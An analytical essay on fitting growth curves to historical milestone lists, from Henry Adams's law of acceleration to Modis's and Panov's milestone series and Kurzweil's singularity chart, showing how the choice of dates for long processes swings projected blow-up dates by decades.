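# Fitted growth curves in technological forecasting and the problem of treating long processes as events

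## Growth curves, events and processes: the basic ideas

Trend extrapolation means drawing a curve through past measurements and extending it into the future. Forecasters use it for single technologies and for much broader trends, such as world population, economic output and the pace of technical change over all of human history. When the curve bends upward steeply enough, extending it can seem to give a date for some drastic change. The credibility of that date depends on the mathematics of the curve and on how dates were assigned to the points along it.

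### Henry Adams's law of acceleration

The American historian Henry Adams made one of the earliest attempts of this kind. In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography dated 1904, he used coal to measure the progress of society. He reckoned that the power the world got from coal had doubled roughly every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He could also have used the weight of coal, which grew more slowly. Each ton gave three to four times as much power in 1900 as in 1840, so on his own figures the weight doubled only every fourteen or fifteen years.

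As a check, he took the 30,000 horsepower of an ocean steamer in 1905 and halved it for every ten years back, which gave 234 horsepower in 1835. He thought this accurate enough, though he cited no real engine from 1835 for comparison. He had no statistics from before 1820, but he still suggested a doubling every twenty-five or fifty years for the eighteenth century and a similar rate back to 1400, on the grounds that "the period matters little until the acceleration itself is admitted". He also expected every American alive in 2000 to know how to control unlimited power.

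A constant doubling time doesn't give an end date, and Adams got his from a separate argument. In a 1909 essay, which his brother published in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919), he proposed that human thought passes through phases as water passes from ice to liquid to steam, and that the length of each phase in years is the square root of the length of the one before. He dated the "Mechanical Phase" from 1600 to 1900, and its 300 years implied an earlier Religious Phase of 90,000 years. An Electric Phase of seventeen and a half years would follow, then an Ethereal Phase of about four, and thought would reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. He noted that if the Mechanical Phase lasted another hundred years, the Ethereal Phase would be hardly any longer but would end in about 2025. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, count Adams as a forerunner of later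 thinking about runaway technology and give his date as 2025, though the essay offers it only as an alternative to 1921.

The limit Adams calculated depends heavily on when the Mechanical Phase ended and on the unit of time used. Adams admitted that the start of the phase was uncertain by two hundred years or more, but this hardly affects the result. A start in 1500 puts the limit at about 1924, and a start in 1700 puts it at about 1918. Changing the end of the phase, however, moves the limit by almost the same number of years. Adams himself thought the phase might have closed around 1870, with the dynamo, which would put the limit at about 1890, nearly two decades before he wrote the essay. The unit is a more serious problem, because the square root of a duration depends on it. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of that is 60 months, or five years instead of seventeen.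 Worked in months, the limit falls in 1905.

Adams's argument is odd, but it has the same parts as any later extrapolation. He chose a series, fitted a curve to it and read off a date. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) describes modern practice in nearly the same terms. Forecasters find the curve that best fits the historical data and extend it, and their success depends on choosing a suitable curve. It also depends on the choice of series. Adams conceded that most historians would see a distinct change of thought around the year 500, when one god replaced many, but he decided that this was only a speeding-up and left it out. Had he counted it, the phase before 1600 would have lasted 1,100 years, and by his curve the next one should have lasted 33.

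### Three growth equations

Nearly all the work in this field uses one of three curves. Write $N$ for the quantity, $t$ for time and $dN/dt$ for the speed at which $N$ increases. Exponential growth follows

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = kN, \qquad N(t) = N_0 e^{kt},$$

where $N_0$ is the starting size and $k$ the growth rate. The rate is a constant percentage of whatever is already there, so the doubling time is constant as well, at $\ln 2/k$, or about 69 years for growth of 1% a year. Adams's ten-year doublings correspond to about 7% a year.

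Hyperbolic growth follows

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = kN^{1+\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon > 0.$$

The percentage growth rate is now $kN^{\varepsilon}$, which rises as $N$ rises. A population might behave this way if every extra person added ideas that helped all the others to multiply. The solution is

$$N(t) = \frac{N_0}{(1 - t/t^*)^{1/\varepsilon}}, \qquad t^* = \frac{1}{\varepsilon k N_0^{\varepsilon}},$$

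and at $t^*$, the blow-up date, the denominator reaches zero and the formula reaches infinity. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, use the same equation and point out that any positive $\varepsilon$ is enough, however small. Since $kN_0^{\varepsilon}$ is just the growth rate at the start, the date is easy to work out: with $\varepsilon = 1$ and an initial growth rate of 0.5% a year, blow-up is 200 years away.

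Logistic growth has a ceiling, $K$:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = kN\left(1 - \frac{N}{K}\right), \qquad N(t) = \frac{K N_0 e^{kt}}{K - N_0 + N_0 e^{kt}}.$$

While $N$ is far below $K$, the bracket in the first equation is close to 1, so the equation is approximately the exponential one. *The modellers' encounter with ecological theory* (2013), a paper on models of mite populations, treats exponential growth as the logistic case in which the ceiling becomes arbitrarily large.

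The table shows how a quantity that starts at 1 grows under each rule. The exponential version doubles every 100 years. In the hyperbolic version, which has $\varepsilon = 1$, the first doubling takes 100 years, the second 50, the third 25, and so on. The logistic version has the same $k$ as the exponential one and a ceiling of 100.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
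| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 1.98 |
| 150 | 2.83 | 4 | 2.78 |
| 175 | 3.36 | 8 | 3.29 |
| 200 | 4 | blow-up | 3.88 |
| 300 | 8 | – | 7.48 |
| 500 | 32 | – | 24.4 |
| 1,000 | 1,024 | – | 91.2 |

The hyperbolic column stops because its doubling times, 100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 years and so on, never add up to more than 200 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into two centuries. The first ten, which multiply the quantity by 1,024, take about 199 years and ten months. The exponential version takes a thousand years to double ten times and then keeps growing. Yet during the first century the two curves never differ by more than about 6%. Someone with rough data from that century could fit either curve, but only the hyperbolic one would give a blow-up date.

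The logistic column can mislead in a similar way. In year 300 its value is 7.48, while the exponential value is 8. With a ceiling of 1,000 instead of 100, the logistic value would be 7.94. An observer in that year whose measurements are off by 10% can't tell a ceiling of 100 from a ceiling of 1,000, or from no ceiling. The early part of an S-curve gives good information about the growth rate but very little about where growth will stop. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) likewise reports that an estimate of the ceiling from early and middle observations alone had an extremely wide confidence region.

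### How the curves look on a chart

On ordinary axes, exponential and hyperbolic growth look much alike, with a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise. A logistic curve looks S-shaped only if the data extend past its midpoint. The three are easier to tell apart on a semi-logarithmic chart, where time has an ordinary scale and each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, hyperbolic growth bends upward, and logistic growth starts out straight and then flattens toward its upper limit. Johansen and Sornette plotted world population this way from the year 0 to 1998, saw a strong upward bend, and rejected the exponential model.

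On a log-log chart, equal distances along either axis represent equal ratios. A hyperbola becomes a straight line with slope $-1/\varepsilon$ if the time axis shows the years left before the blow-up date, so whoever draws the chart must choose that date first. An exponential curve on the same axes flattens out as the chosen date approaches. Johansen and Sornette tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 on the same population figures. The fits varied in quality, but all three captured the acceleration in the later part of the record. A fairly straight line on such a chart is therefore weak evidence for the particular date used to draw it.

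When $\varepsilon = 1$, plotting $1/N$ tests for hyperbolic growth without needing the blow-up date in advance. *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (2015) uses this test, identifying growth as hyperbolic if the reciprocals fall along a straight line, which reaches zero at the blow-up date. *The Postulate of the Three Regimes of Economic Growth Contradicted by Data* (2016) applies it to economic output. If economies had gone through a "takeoff", as the economist Oded Galor holds, the line should turn sharply downward there. Where it stays straight, the paper argues, the mechanism of growth did not change. The paper is right that a smooth hyperbola on ordinary axes looks as if something happened near the bend. It is less clear whether the data are good enough to support the argument, because reciprocals compress the large recent values near zero and spread out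 the small early ones, which are the worst measured.

### The blow-up date and the technological singularity

Mathematicians call a point where a function goes to infinity a singularity. Futurists borrowed the word, and people have confused the two meanings ever since.

The blow-up date comes from the formula and, as Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024) stress in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, specifically from equations in which time is continuous. A model that advances in steps of fixed length can grow very fast, but its value is finite at every finite time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a study of AI systems that help to build their own successors, Ord (2026) shows that a stepwise process can blow up only if its steps shrink toward zero fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. If the steps have any minimum length, there is no blow-up. His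 example is a 1985 toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which machines do the research that speeds up machines. Computing speed doubles after two years, then after one more, then after another half a year, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

Ord also shows that growth can outpace every exponential without becoming infinite in finite time, as in $dN/dt = N\log N$. Evidence that growth is speeding up is therefore not enough to support a date at which it becomes infinite. Adams's square-root rule is an unintended example. He reached a limit because he ran out of phases, but if the rule is continued beyond the Ethereal Phase, it gives phases of about 2 years, 1.4 years and 1.2 years, which approach one year each and so never add up to a finite total.

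The technological singularity is the claim that technical change will become too fast for people to follow or control. Fisher and Severini trace the idea from a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, through the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects the singularity in the mid-2040s. They also cite a count of nine overlapping versions. The claim doesn't require a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil plots milestones from the first life to modern technology and describes the overall pattern as exponential, and an exponential has no such date. Heinz von Foerster's 1960 formula for world population does reach infinity, in 2026, but it concerns only the number of people and so doesn't imply a technological singularity.

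Almost nobody who fits these curves expects the quantity to become infinite. Johansen and Sornette call singularities idealizations that foreshadow a change of regime, and Ord assumes that something will stop the real process before $t^*$. The date therefore reliably gives only the latest time by which the formula must fail. It can't be used to predict whether the failure will be a collapse, a plateau or a gentle slowing, or how long before $t^*$ it will begin.

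### Events and processes

The discussion so far has taken the data points for granted. That is reasonable for a population count, because a census has a date, but it is an assumption for a list of great changes, because someone has to decide when each change took place.

Suppose one change begins in year 0 and is complete in year 1,000, and the next happens quickly in year 100,000. The gap between them is 100,000 years if we date the first change by its beginning and 99,000 if we date it by its end, a 1% difference that would be too small to see on a chart. If the second change happens in year 2,000 instead, the gap is either 2,000 years or 1,000. Researchers who work with lists of such changes often take one divided by the gap as the rate of change, as Bellina and colleagues do, so the choice of date alone can double the rate. If the second change happens in year 1,100, that choice can alter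 the rate by a factor of eleven.

Whether a change is an event or a process depends on its duration divided by the gap to the next change. When that ratio is small, the change is an event, and a single date does no harm. When the ratio is near one, the change is a process, and a single date leaves out most of what a forecaster needs to know. When the ratio is above one, the changes overlap, and even their order can depend on which part of each the list-maker dates. The same change can therefore be an event in one list and a process in another.

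Adams's turning point of 1600 can be treated as an event relative to the phase before it, but it is a long process relative to the phase after it. He allowed that historians might place it at the arrival of printing, the discovery of America, the telescope, or the mechanics of Newton's generation as late as 1700. That spread of two centuries is negligible compared with the 90,000 years he assigned to the earlier phase, but it is two-thirds of the 300 years he assigned to the later one. For the next turning point, the close of the Mechanical Phase, he hesitated between 1870 and 1900, a range longer than the entire Electric Phase that was supposed to follow.

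Adams knew the objection that phases of thought have always existed side by side, but he dismissed it as irrelevant to whether the law held. Overlap may be irrelevant to whether thought moves through phases at all, but it matters for dating them, because overlapping phases have no single boundary from which to count. In an accelerating series, this problem is worst for the most recent boundaries. Unless the changes themselves get shorter as fast as the gaps between them do, a list that begins with events will end with processes. The last boundary on Adams's list was the one that most needed a precise date, and changing that date moved his limit from 1921 to 2025.

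## Making the data series: giving one date to a long process

Henry Adams chose and dated a handful of phases himself. Modern authors who extend this kind of argument mostly use longer lists, and two of these appear often. Theodore Modis, a physicist turned business forecaster, published a series of "canonical milestones" from the Big Bang to the Internet, which Ray Kurzweil used in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Alexander Panov, a Russian physicist, compiled about twenty "phase transitions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc.

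Anyone who makes such a list has to decide which changes to include, which to merge into one entry, and what date to give each entry. Compilers can make four kinds of error in doing so. They may merge old changes while splitting recent ones, date a change by its earliest surviving evidence, list overlapping changes as if they happened one after another, or choose one date for a process that could reasonably be given many.

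### Where the entries came from

Modis first tried twenty milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics objected that the choice could be biased, so he looked for other people's lists. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) combined thirteen lists, including timelines from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History, the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", and one Modis compiled himself. He divided the resulting 302 dates into time buckets that widen with age, chosen so that each contained one cluster of dates, and used the peak of each cluster as the date of a canonical milestone. This gave 28 milestones, or 27 without the Big Bang, which Kurzweil left out.

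Of the thirteen compilers, only Modis and the biochemist Paul Boyer set out to name the 25 most significant milestones in the history of the universe, and Modis had to supply Boyer's dates. Sagan was fitting 15 billion years into a calendar year, in which one second stands for about 475 years. Ten of his entries, dated from 4,800 to 500 years ago, are 400 or 500 years apart, or one per second of his calendar. Modis remarked that the one-second intervals seemed to determine Sagan's choices, but he kept the entries. One of them is the only date in the thirteen lists between 1,000 and 1,900 years ago, and it supplied the canonical milestone "Zero and decimals invented, Rome falls, Moslem conquest".

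Modis groups three changes into one milestone and dates it to 1,440 years before 2000, or about AD 560. That date fits none of them. The last western Roman emperor lost his throne in 476, the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta set out rules for calculating with zero in 628, and the Muslim conquests began in the 630s.

Panov's entries are often periods. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018) prints both lists in full, with the ranges from Panov's 2005 Russian version. The Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms in the early fossil record, runs from 590 to 510 million years ago. The Neolithic revolution, when people took up farming, runs from 12,000 to 9,000 years ago, the urban revolution from 4000 to 3000 BC, and the beginning of the Middle Ages from AD 400 to 630. An English version from the same year gives single dates for several of these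 entries, including 570 million years ago for the Cambrian explosion and AD 500 for the beginning of the Middle Ages.

Korotayev used the Russian version and took the midpoint of each range. This rule is reasonable, but it does not show how much the gaps could vary. The gap between Panov's Neolithic and urban revolutions is about 5,000 years between midpoints, 3,000 from the end of the first to the start of the second, and 7,000 from the start of the first to the end of the second.

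Although the two lists have a similar purpose, Korotayev found only one entry with more or less the same name and date in both, the origin of life 4 billion years ago. Both lists also have an entry for 1950, but Modis uses it for DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy, while Panov uses it for the time when most workers in industrial countries had moved into information and services. Panov's final entry is the end of the communist bloc in 1991, whereas Modis dates the Internet to 1995.

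### Merging old changes and splitting recent ones

Modis dates his milestone for the Cambrian explosion to 430 million years ago. None of his thirteen sources puts the explosion that late; their dates for it, or for the start of the Cambrian period, lie between 570 and 500 million years ago. His date is later because it averages a cluster of events that also includes the first land plants, insects, amphibians, trees and reptiles, which the sources place as recently as 330 million years ago. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) acknowledged that, because of this averaging, some milestones, such as the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, "may appear dated somewhat off". The asteroid appears at 55 million years ago, while the sources that date it give 65 or 66 million.

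Merging events into one milestone also hides the gaps between them. Modis's sources would allow three entries instead of the single one at 430 million years ago: the Cambrian explosion at 530 million, plants on land at 420 million and reptiles at 340 million. The next canonical milestone, the first mammals, is at 210 million. The list would then have gaps of 110, 80 and 130 million years instead of one of 220 million, and the rate of change in that part of the record would roughly double.

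The three most recent milestones fall within one century, at 1900, 1950 and 1995. Pooling many lists does not work for this period, because only Modis's own list covers the twentieth century, apart from one catch-all entry by Sagan for the present day. Modis says he included his list partly for that reason. He based his error bars on the spread of dates within each cluster. The last few clusters contain only one date each, so he assigned them the average error of the others, a step he calls arbitrary.

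Modis replies to charges of selective merging that he keeps only the most important milestones, which should be roughly comparable. He defines importance as the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. Nobody can use that definition to choose the milestones, because the time until the next one is unknown until the list is finished. Someone still has to judge whether the spread of plants onto land deserves its own entry as much as the transistor does.

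The judgement about what counts as a milestone can change. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) shortened the human part of the list to fourteen milestones and dropped two of the old ones, the differentiation of human DNA types and techniques for starting fire. Fire-starting had been the milestone after rock art, so removing it lengthens the gap after rock art from 16,600 years to almost 30,000. Modis takes a milestone's complexity to be inversely proportional to the gap after it, so rock art loses nearly half its value. He also added "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media" at 2023. In the 2024 paper, he had counted no milestones since the Internet and treated their absence as evidence against exponential acceleration.

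### Dating by the first surviving evidence

The fossil record shows how much a date can depend on what survives. *At the Origin of Animals* recounts that palaeontologists long placed the start of the animal record close to the first trilobites, hard-shelled sea animals whose remains are common. After the Second World War, discoveries in Siberia revealed a thick series of older rocks full of small shelly fossils, which showed that trilobites arrived fairly late. *Reassessing a cryptic history of early trilobite evolution* dates their first appearance to about 521 million years ago.

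Geologists now place the base of the Cambrian at about 540 million years ago, at a point in the rocks of Newfoundland where a particular group of burrows first appears. *Were the First Trace Fossils Really Burrows* explains that they chose burrows because burrowing is typical of animals and leaves marks that preserve easily. The same paper lists preserved muscle tissue and crawling trails from around 565 million years ago, so the marker is later than the first animals. It also precedes the height of the Cambrian explosion, since *Ecological innovations in the Cambrian* describes the lowest Cambrian rocks as rather sparse in diversity.

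*Centimeter-wide worm-like fossils from the lowest Cambrian of South China* dates the whole explosion to roughly 541 to 509 million years ago. Small shelly fossils characterize the first 20 million years, and the exceptionally preserved soft-bodied animals come later. These are defensible start and end dates, and they give a midpoint of 525 million years ago and a duration of about 32 million years. *The two phases of the Cambrian Explosion*, a count of 1,188 skeletal species from Siberia, instead proposes two successive phases, beginning just before the Cambrian and separated by an extinction. A compiler who accepted that proposal could enter the explosion as two events.

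The larger dispute is about how much history came before the fossils. Biologists can use differences between the genes of living animals to estimate when their lineages separated. According to *Survival and selection biases in early animal evolution*, such estimates have consistently put the origin of bilaterians, the group that includes insects, worms and vertebrates, tens to hundreds of millions of years before the Cambrian. The same paper identifies a bias that makes these estimates too old, but it also says that reading the fossil record more or less literally is probably the minority view. The choice of date considerably changes the gap to the next entry in Panov's milestone list, the rise of the reptiles at 235 million years ago. The gap is 306 million years if the list uses an explosion that began 541 million years ago, and 506 million if it uses an origin 200 million years earlier.

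This error makes dates too recent, because the first surviving trace of a change can't be older than the change itself unless someone has misidentified it. New finds therefore tend to push dates back. The delay between a change and its first surviving trace is also shorter for more recent changes. It may be tens of millions of years for soft-bodied animals and thousands for early farming, but it is close to zero for anything that left dated documents.

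### Changes that overlap

Panov dates an "Upper Palaeolithic revolution" to 40,000 years ago, when modern humans took the lead in cultural development and imitative art became widespread. Modis dates rock art to 35,800 years ago. Both dates follow an older archaeological view that art, ornaments and new kinds of tools appeared together, fairly suddenly, in Europe. Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks challenged that view in *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2000). They reviewed the African evidence and found the supposed parts of the revolution at sites widely separated in place and time, many of them tens of thousands of years older than the European ones. Stone blades and ground pigment go back roughly 280,000 years, fishing and bone tools go back roughly 100,000, and beads and images appeared later.

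On this account, modern human behaviour took some 240,000 years to assemble, with a defensible start about 280,000 years ago and an end about 40,000 years ago. The midpoint is 160,000 years ago, although the date by which half of the behaviours had appeared is probably nearer 100,000 years ago. The archaeologist Richard Klein has instead argued for a rapid change about 50,000 years ago. If he is right, the entry can be treated as an event, and a compiler who chooses a single date is in effect accepting his view.

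If McBrearty and Brooks are right, the process spans Modis's entries for the differentiation of human DNA types (200,000 years ago) and the first burials (105,700), as well as Panov's entry for Neanderthal culture (150,000 to 100,000). The changes then have no single order, because modern behaviour comes before all three if it is dated by its start and after them if it is dated by its end. The gaps between changes also depend on which dates are used. The gap between modern behaviour and the domestication of cereals could be anything from about 28,500 years, measured from the end of the first to the start of the second, to about 271,500 years, measured from the start of the first to the end of the second.

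Modis's 2002 and 2026 lists put *Homo sapiens* and the domestication of fire in opposite orders. The 2002 series dates *Homo sapiens* to 555,000 years ago and fire to 325,000, while the 2026 list dates fire to 700,000 and *Homo sapiens* to 300,000. The sources he collected for the original series could support either order, because they date fire anywhere from 230,000 to 1.3 million years ago and *Homo sapiens* anywhere from 100,000 to 1.7 million. Part of that spread comes from finds and part from disagreement over what counts as *Homo sapiens* or as controlling fire.

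### Choosing one date from a process

Even when specialists agree on the course of a change, they can date it in several ways. One of Modis's sources, a timeline by the biochemist David Nelson, has three entries for oxygen in the atmosphere. Iron-rich rocks that imply oxygen from photosynthesis appeared 3.7 billion years ago, oxygen began to build up in the air 2 billion years ago, and it reached its present level 1.5 billion years ago. Any of the three could serve as the date of "atmospheric oxygen", and the earliest and latest are 2.2 billion years apart.

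The domestication of plants is better documented, because excavated grain shows how far the process had gone at a given time. Wild cereals drop their ripe grain, while domesticated ones hold it until someone harvests it. Dorian Fuller and other archaeobotanists, who study ancient plant remains, count the two types at successive dates. In 2009, Fuller and his colleagues reported that at Tianluoshan, near the lower Yangtze, the grain-holding type rose from 27% to 39% of the rice over about 300 years. At that pace the whole change would take 2,500 years. In south-west Asia people were cultivating wild cereals by about 11,500 years ago, but domesticated types did not prevail until about 8,500 years ago. The process therefore took about 3,000 years, and its midpoint was about 10,000 years ago. People elsewhere domesticated other crops, some thousands of years later.

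Panov's range of 12,000 to 9,000 years ago fits this evidence quite well. Modis's date is harder to pin down. Korotayev's copy of the list puts agriculture at 11,000 years ago and techniques for starting fire at 19,200. Modis had published the two dates the other way round in a popular article, and Korotayev dismisses that swap as a misprint, but Modis printed it again in 2024. The raw data suggest why. Sagan's calendar puts agriculture 40 seconds before midnight, which converts to 19,000 years ago. The only source that mentions fire-starting techniques, Modis's own list, puts them at 10,000 years ago, but it puts agriculture there too, so agriculture has dates in both clusters. Fitting a curve would not reveal the problem, because the fit uses only the dates and gives the same result if two labels are swapped.

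The table compares the three cases with the gaps that follow them in Panov's list. Where he gives a range of dates, the gap is calculated using the midpoint. Dates are in years ago.

| Change | Start | Midpoint | End | Duration | Gap to Panov's next entry | Duration ÷ gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambrian explosion | 541 million | 525 million | 509 million | 32 million | 315 million | 0.1 |
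| Modern human behaviour (McBrearty and Brooks) | 280,000 | 160,000 | 40,000 | 240,000 | 29,500 | 8 |
| Cereal domestication, south-west Asia | 11,500 | 10,000 | 8,500 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 0.6 |

The Cambrian explosion lasted ten thousand times as long as domestication, but it is the only one of the three in this list that comes close to being an event, because it was short compared with the gap that follows it. Dating it by its start instead of its end changes that gap by about 12%. The same choice for domestication doubles the gap to the urban revolution, from 3,000 to 6,000 years. In Modis's list, the length of the Cambrian explosion causes less error than the merging, which dates the explosion about 80 million years after it ended.

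### Why the overall shape survives

None of these errors changes the chart's appearance much. The ages in Modis's list run from 10 billion years to five years, a little over nine powers of ten. On a logarithmic axis 30 centimetres long covering that range, doubling an age moves its point by about one centimetre. Moving the Cambrian milestone from 430 to 525 million years ago shifts its point by less than three millimetres. The gaps between milestones would still shrink from billions of years to decades under any plausible re-dating.

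Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, recalls having many complaints about the accuracy, selection and dating of the milestones. He also gives his reason for coming to take the lists seriously, which is that nearly the same hyperbola fits both Modis's series and Panov's. Modis and Panov worked without knowing of each other, and Panov's Russian list shared no source with Modis's. The match is good evidence against the suspicion that either man adjusted his dates to produce a curve, and it shows that the general shape doesn't depend on any particular date. It can't rule out that both men, when choosing what to list, spread their entries over time in a similar way.

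### Why the projected date does not survive

A blow-up date is given in years, and an error too small to see on a logarithmic chart can amount to decades. In the hyperbola that Korotayev fitted to Modis's list, the gap after each milestone is very nearly half the time from that milestone to the blow-up date. Each gap therefore gives its own estimate of the blow-up date, which is the year of the earlier milestone plus twice the gap.

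$$t^* = t_1 + 2\,(t_2 - t_1) = 2t_2 - t_1$$

Here $t_1$ is the date of the earlier milestone and $t_2$ the date of the later one. Moving $t_2$ by one year moves the blow-up date by two years in the same direction, and moving $t_1$ by one year moves the blow-up date by one year in the opposite direction.

The last gap in Modis's list runs from 1950 to 1995, the date he gives for the Internet. That year the United States government retired the network's publicly funded backbone and left the traffic to commercial carriers. The Internet could equally well date from 1969, when the first computers exchanged messages over its predecessor, the ARPANET, or from 1983, when the ARPANET adopted the communication rules the Internet still uses.

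| Date given to the Internet | Gap from 1950 | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 19 years | 1988 |
| 1983 | 33 years | 2016 |
| 1995 | 45 years | 2040 |

All three dates are defensible, and two of the resulting blow-up dates have already passed. The milestone also includes the sequencing of the human genome. Scientists announced the first draft in 2000, and using that date would put the blow-up at 2050. The 1950 entry is no more exact. It combines the first nuclear reactor (1942), the transistor (1947), the structure of DNA (1953) and Sputnik (1957) with the Cold War, which lasted until about 1991. If the Internet stays at 1995, moving the 1950 entry to 1942 gives a blow-up date of 2048, and moving it to 1957 gives 2033.

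Fitting the curve to the whole list reduces the effect of any one date. Refitting all of Modis's milestones with a simple hyperbola, by least squares on the logarithms, gives blow-up dates of roughly 1990, 2012 and 2027 for the three Internet dates. The range is still more than 35 years because the blow-up date depends almost entirely on the last four or five milestones. The twenty or so ancient milestones can establish the slope of the line, but they barely constrain when it ends. Moving the blow-up from 2029 to 2059 changes the time from the invention of agriculture to the blow-up by about 0.3%, and the time from 1950 by 38%.

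The same calculation for earlier gaps in Modis's list shows how little they agree.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Gap to the next (years) | Blow-up date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel, writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 2033 |
| Democracy, Buddha | 2,437 | 997 | 1557 |
| Zero, fall of Rome | 1,440 | 901 | 2362 |
| Renaissance, printing | 539 | 314 | 2089 |
| Industrial Revolution | 225 | 125 | 2025 |
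| Modern physics, radio, cars | 100 | 50 | 2000 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 2040 |

The 2033 date in the top row is luck, because dating the wheel and writing 500 years earlier, which is well within the uncertainty, would change it to 2533. Merging milestones would also change it. If Modis had combined the three twentieth-century milestones into one, as he did with the Cambrian and the land plants, their average date would be 1948, 173 years after the Industrial Revolution, and the implied blow-up would be in 2121.

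The date chosen for the Internet affects whether change still appears to be speeding up. Modis's 2026 list dates nuclear energy and DNA to 1949, the Internet to 1995 and artificial intelligence to 2023. The last two gaps are therefore 46 and 28 years, which suggests that milestones are arriving faster. If the Internet is dated to 1983 instead, the gaps are 34 and 40 years, which suggests that they are arriving more slowly.

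Another source of error is the year from which dates are counted, since both compilers give many dates as so many years ago. Modis counts from 2000, although Korotayev suspects that he drew up some of the dates a few years earlier and never adjusted them. Bellina and colleagues print both lists as years before 2020. They converted Panov's recent dates, so that his 1950 entry correctly becomes 70 years ago, but left Modis's ages unchanged. This moves the Internet from 1995 to 2015, and the transistor and the structure of DNA from 1950 to 1970.

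The slip adds 20 years to the results. From Modis's list, Bellina and colleagues obtain a blow-up date of about 2058, give or take 18 years, and they attribute the difference from earlier estimates mainly to fitting technique. Their calculation uses only the ages, so counting from 2000 moves the date to 2038. This correction accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between 2058 and Korotayev's 2029. They also use a step-by-step version of their model to forecast the next canonical milestone for 2045, which becomes 2025 when the ages are counted correctly.

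## Why lists of milestones form a straight line

### Kurzweil's chart and its fifteen lists

The best-known chart of a milestone series is "Countdown to Singularity", from Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The horizontal axis shows each milestone's age in years before the present, and the vertical axis shows the number of years until the next milestone, both on logarithmic scales. The series runs from the origin of life, two billion years before complex cells, to the personal computer, fourteen years before the World Wide Web. The points in between lie close to a straight line. Kurzweil concluded that evolution has sped up continually for billions of years and that human technology continues the acceleration.

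The biologist P. Z. Myers objected that Kurzweil had picked the events arbitrarily. The chart counts mammals, primates and humans as innovations, but the ancestry of cows has similar divisions, so by this measure cattle advanced as fast as humans for the first few billion years. The chart's labels support his objection because they include smaller and smaller groups in the classification of a single species: the class Mammalia, the primates, the superfamily Hominoidea, the family Hominidae, the genus *Homo*, *Homo sapiens* and *Homo sapiens sapiens*. A zoologist could draw up a similar series for domestic cattle, and its last entries would also be recent and close together.

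Kurzweil had already replied to this kind of objection in his book. He pooled fifteen lists of key events, including those of Carl Sagan, the American Museum of Natural History, the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the cosmologists John Barrow and Joseph Silk, and the anthropologist Phillip Tobias. The pooled points formed a thicker band with the same slope. He concluded that the line doesn't depend on his own selection of events.

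The reply answers the charge that Kurzweil chose events to suit himself, but the fifteen lists are less independent than they look. Modis made his canonical milestones from thirteen of them. The chart's legend names Modis twice, for 2002 and 2003. His 2003 article presented the canonical milestones, so if the chart plots those, one of the fifteen lists is an average of the others. The biochemist Paul Boyer's list dates "First humans" to 2.6 million years ago and "Widespread use of stone tools" to 1.7 million, and Sagan's list has the same wording and dates. Modis supplied Boyer's dates and presumably took these from Sagan.

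Some of the individual lists show no acceleration over long stretches. In Sagan's calendar, nine consecutive gaps, from 570 to 210 million years ago, are each exactly 40 million years long, or about one day of his calendar. A list from a symposium of the Institute of Geophysics and Planetary Physics has five consecutive gaps of 100 million years each, from 600 to 100 million years ago. Much of the pooled chart's steady slope comes from changes of scale, because compilers work in tens of millions of years for animals and in centuries for civilizations.

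Two of the lists also contribute points that carry no information about the pace of change. The Britannica list ends with an entry for the present, dated to one year ago. The entry before it is the arrival of modern humans 100,000 years ago, so the chart gives that milestone a gap of 99,999 years. A University of Arizona list likewise jumps from early humans, two million years ago, to the present. Both points line up well with the rest, although they reflect only where each compiler stopped adding milestones.

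### The same quantity on both axes

On this chart a gap can never be longer than the milestone's age, because the next milestone has already happened. Every point must therefore lie below the diagonal on which gap and age are equal. Write $a_i$ for the age of a milestone, $a_{i+1}$ for the age of the next one, and $g_i$ for the gap. Since $g_i = a_i - a_{i+1}$,

$$\log g_i = \log a_i + \log\left(1 - \frac{a_{i+1}}{a_i}\right).$$

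The left side is the point's height on the chart. The first term on the right is its horizontal position, so the age appears on both axes. The second term is the point's distance below the diagonal, and it depends only on the ratio of two neighbouring ages. If that ratio has no trend from the oldest milestones to the most recent, the points follow a line with a slope of 1.

The ratio of gap to age can vary a good deal and the points will still lie close to a straight line. If the gap is between a tenth and nine-tenths of the age, the point is within one power of ten of the diagonal, on a chart that covers about nine powers of ten. The ratios given by Modis's dates for his canonical milestones are well inside those limits.

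| Milestone | Next milestone | Age (years before 2000) | Gap (years) | Gap ÷ age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life on Earth | First complex cells | 4 billion | 1.9 billion | 0.48 |
| Cambrian explosion | First mammals | 430 million | 220 million | 0.51 |
| First orangutans | Chimpanzees and humans diverge | 16.6 million | 11.5 million | 0.69 |
| Techniques for starting fire, first cities | Wheel, writing | 11,000 | 6,093 | 0.55 |
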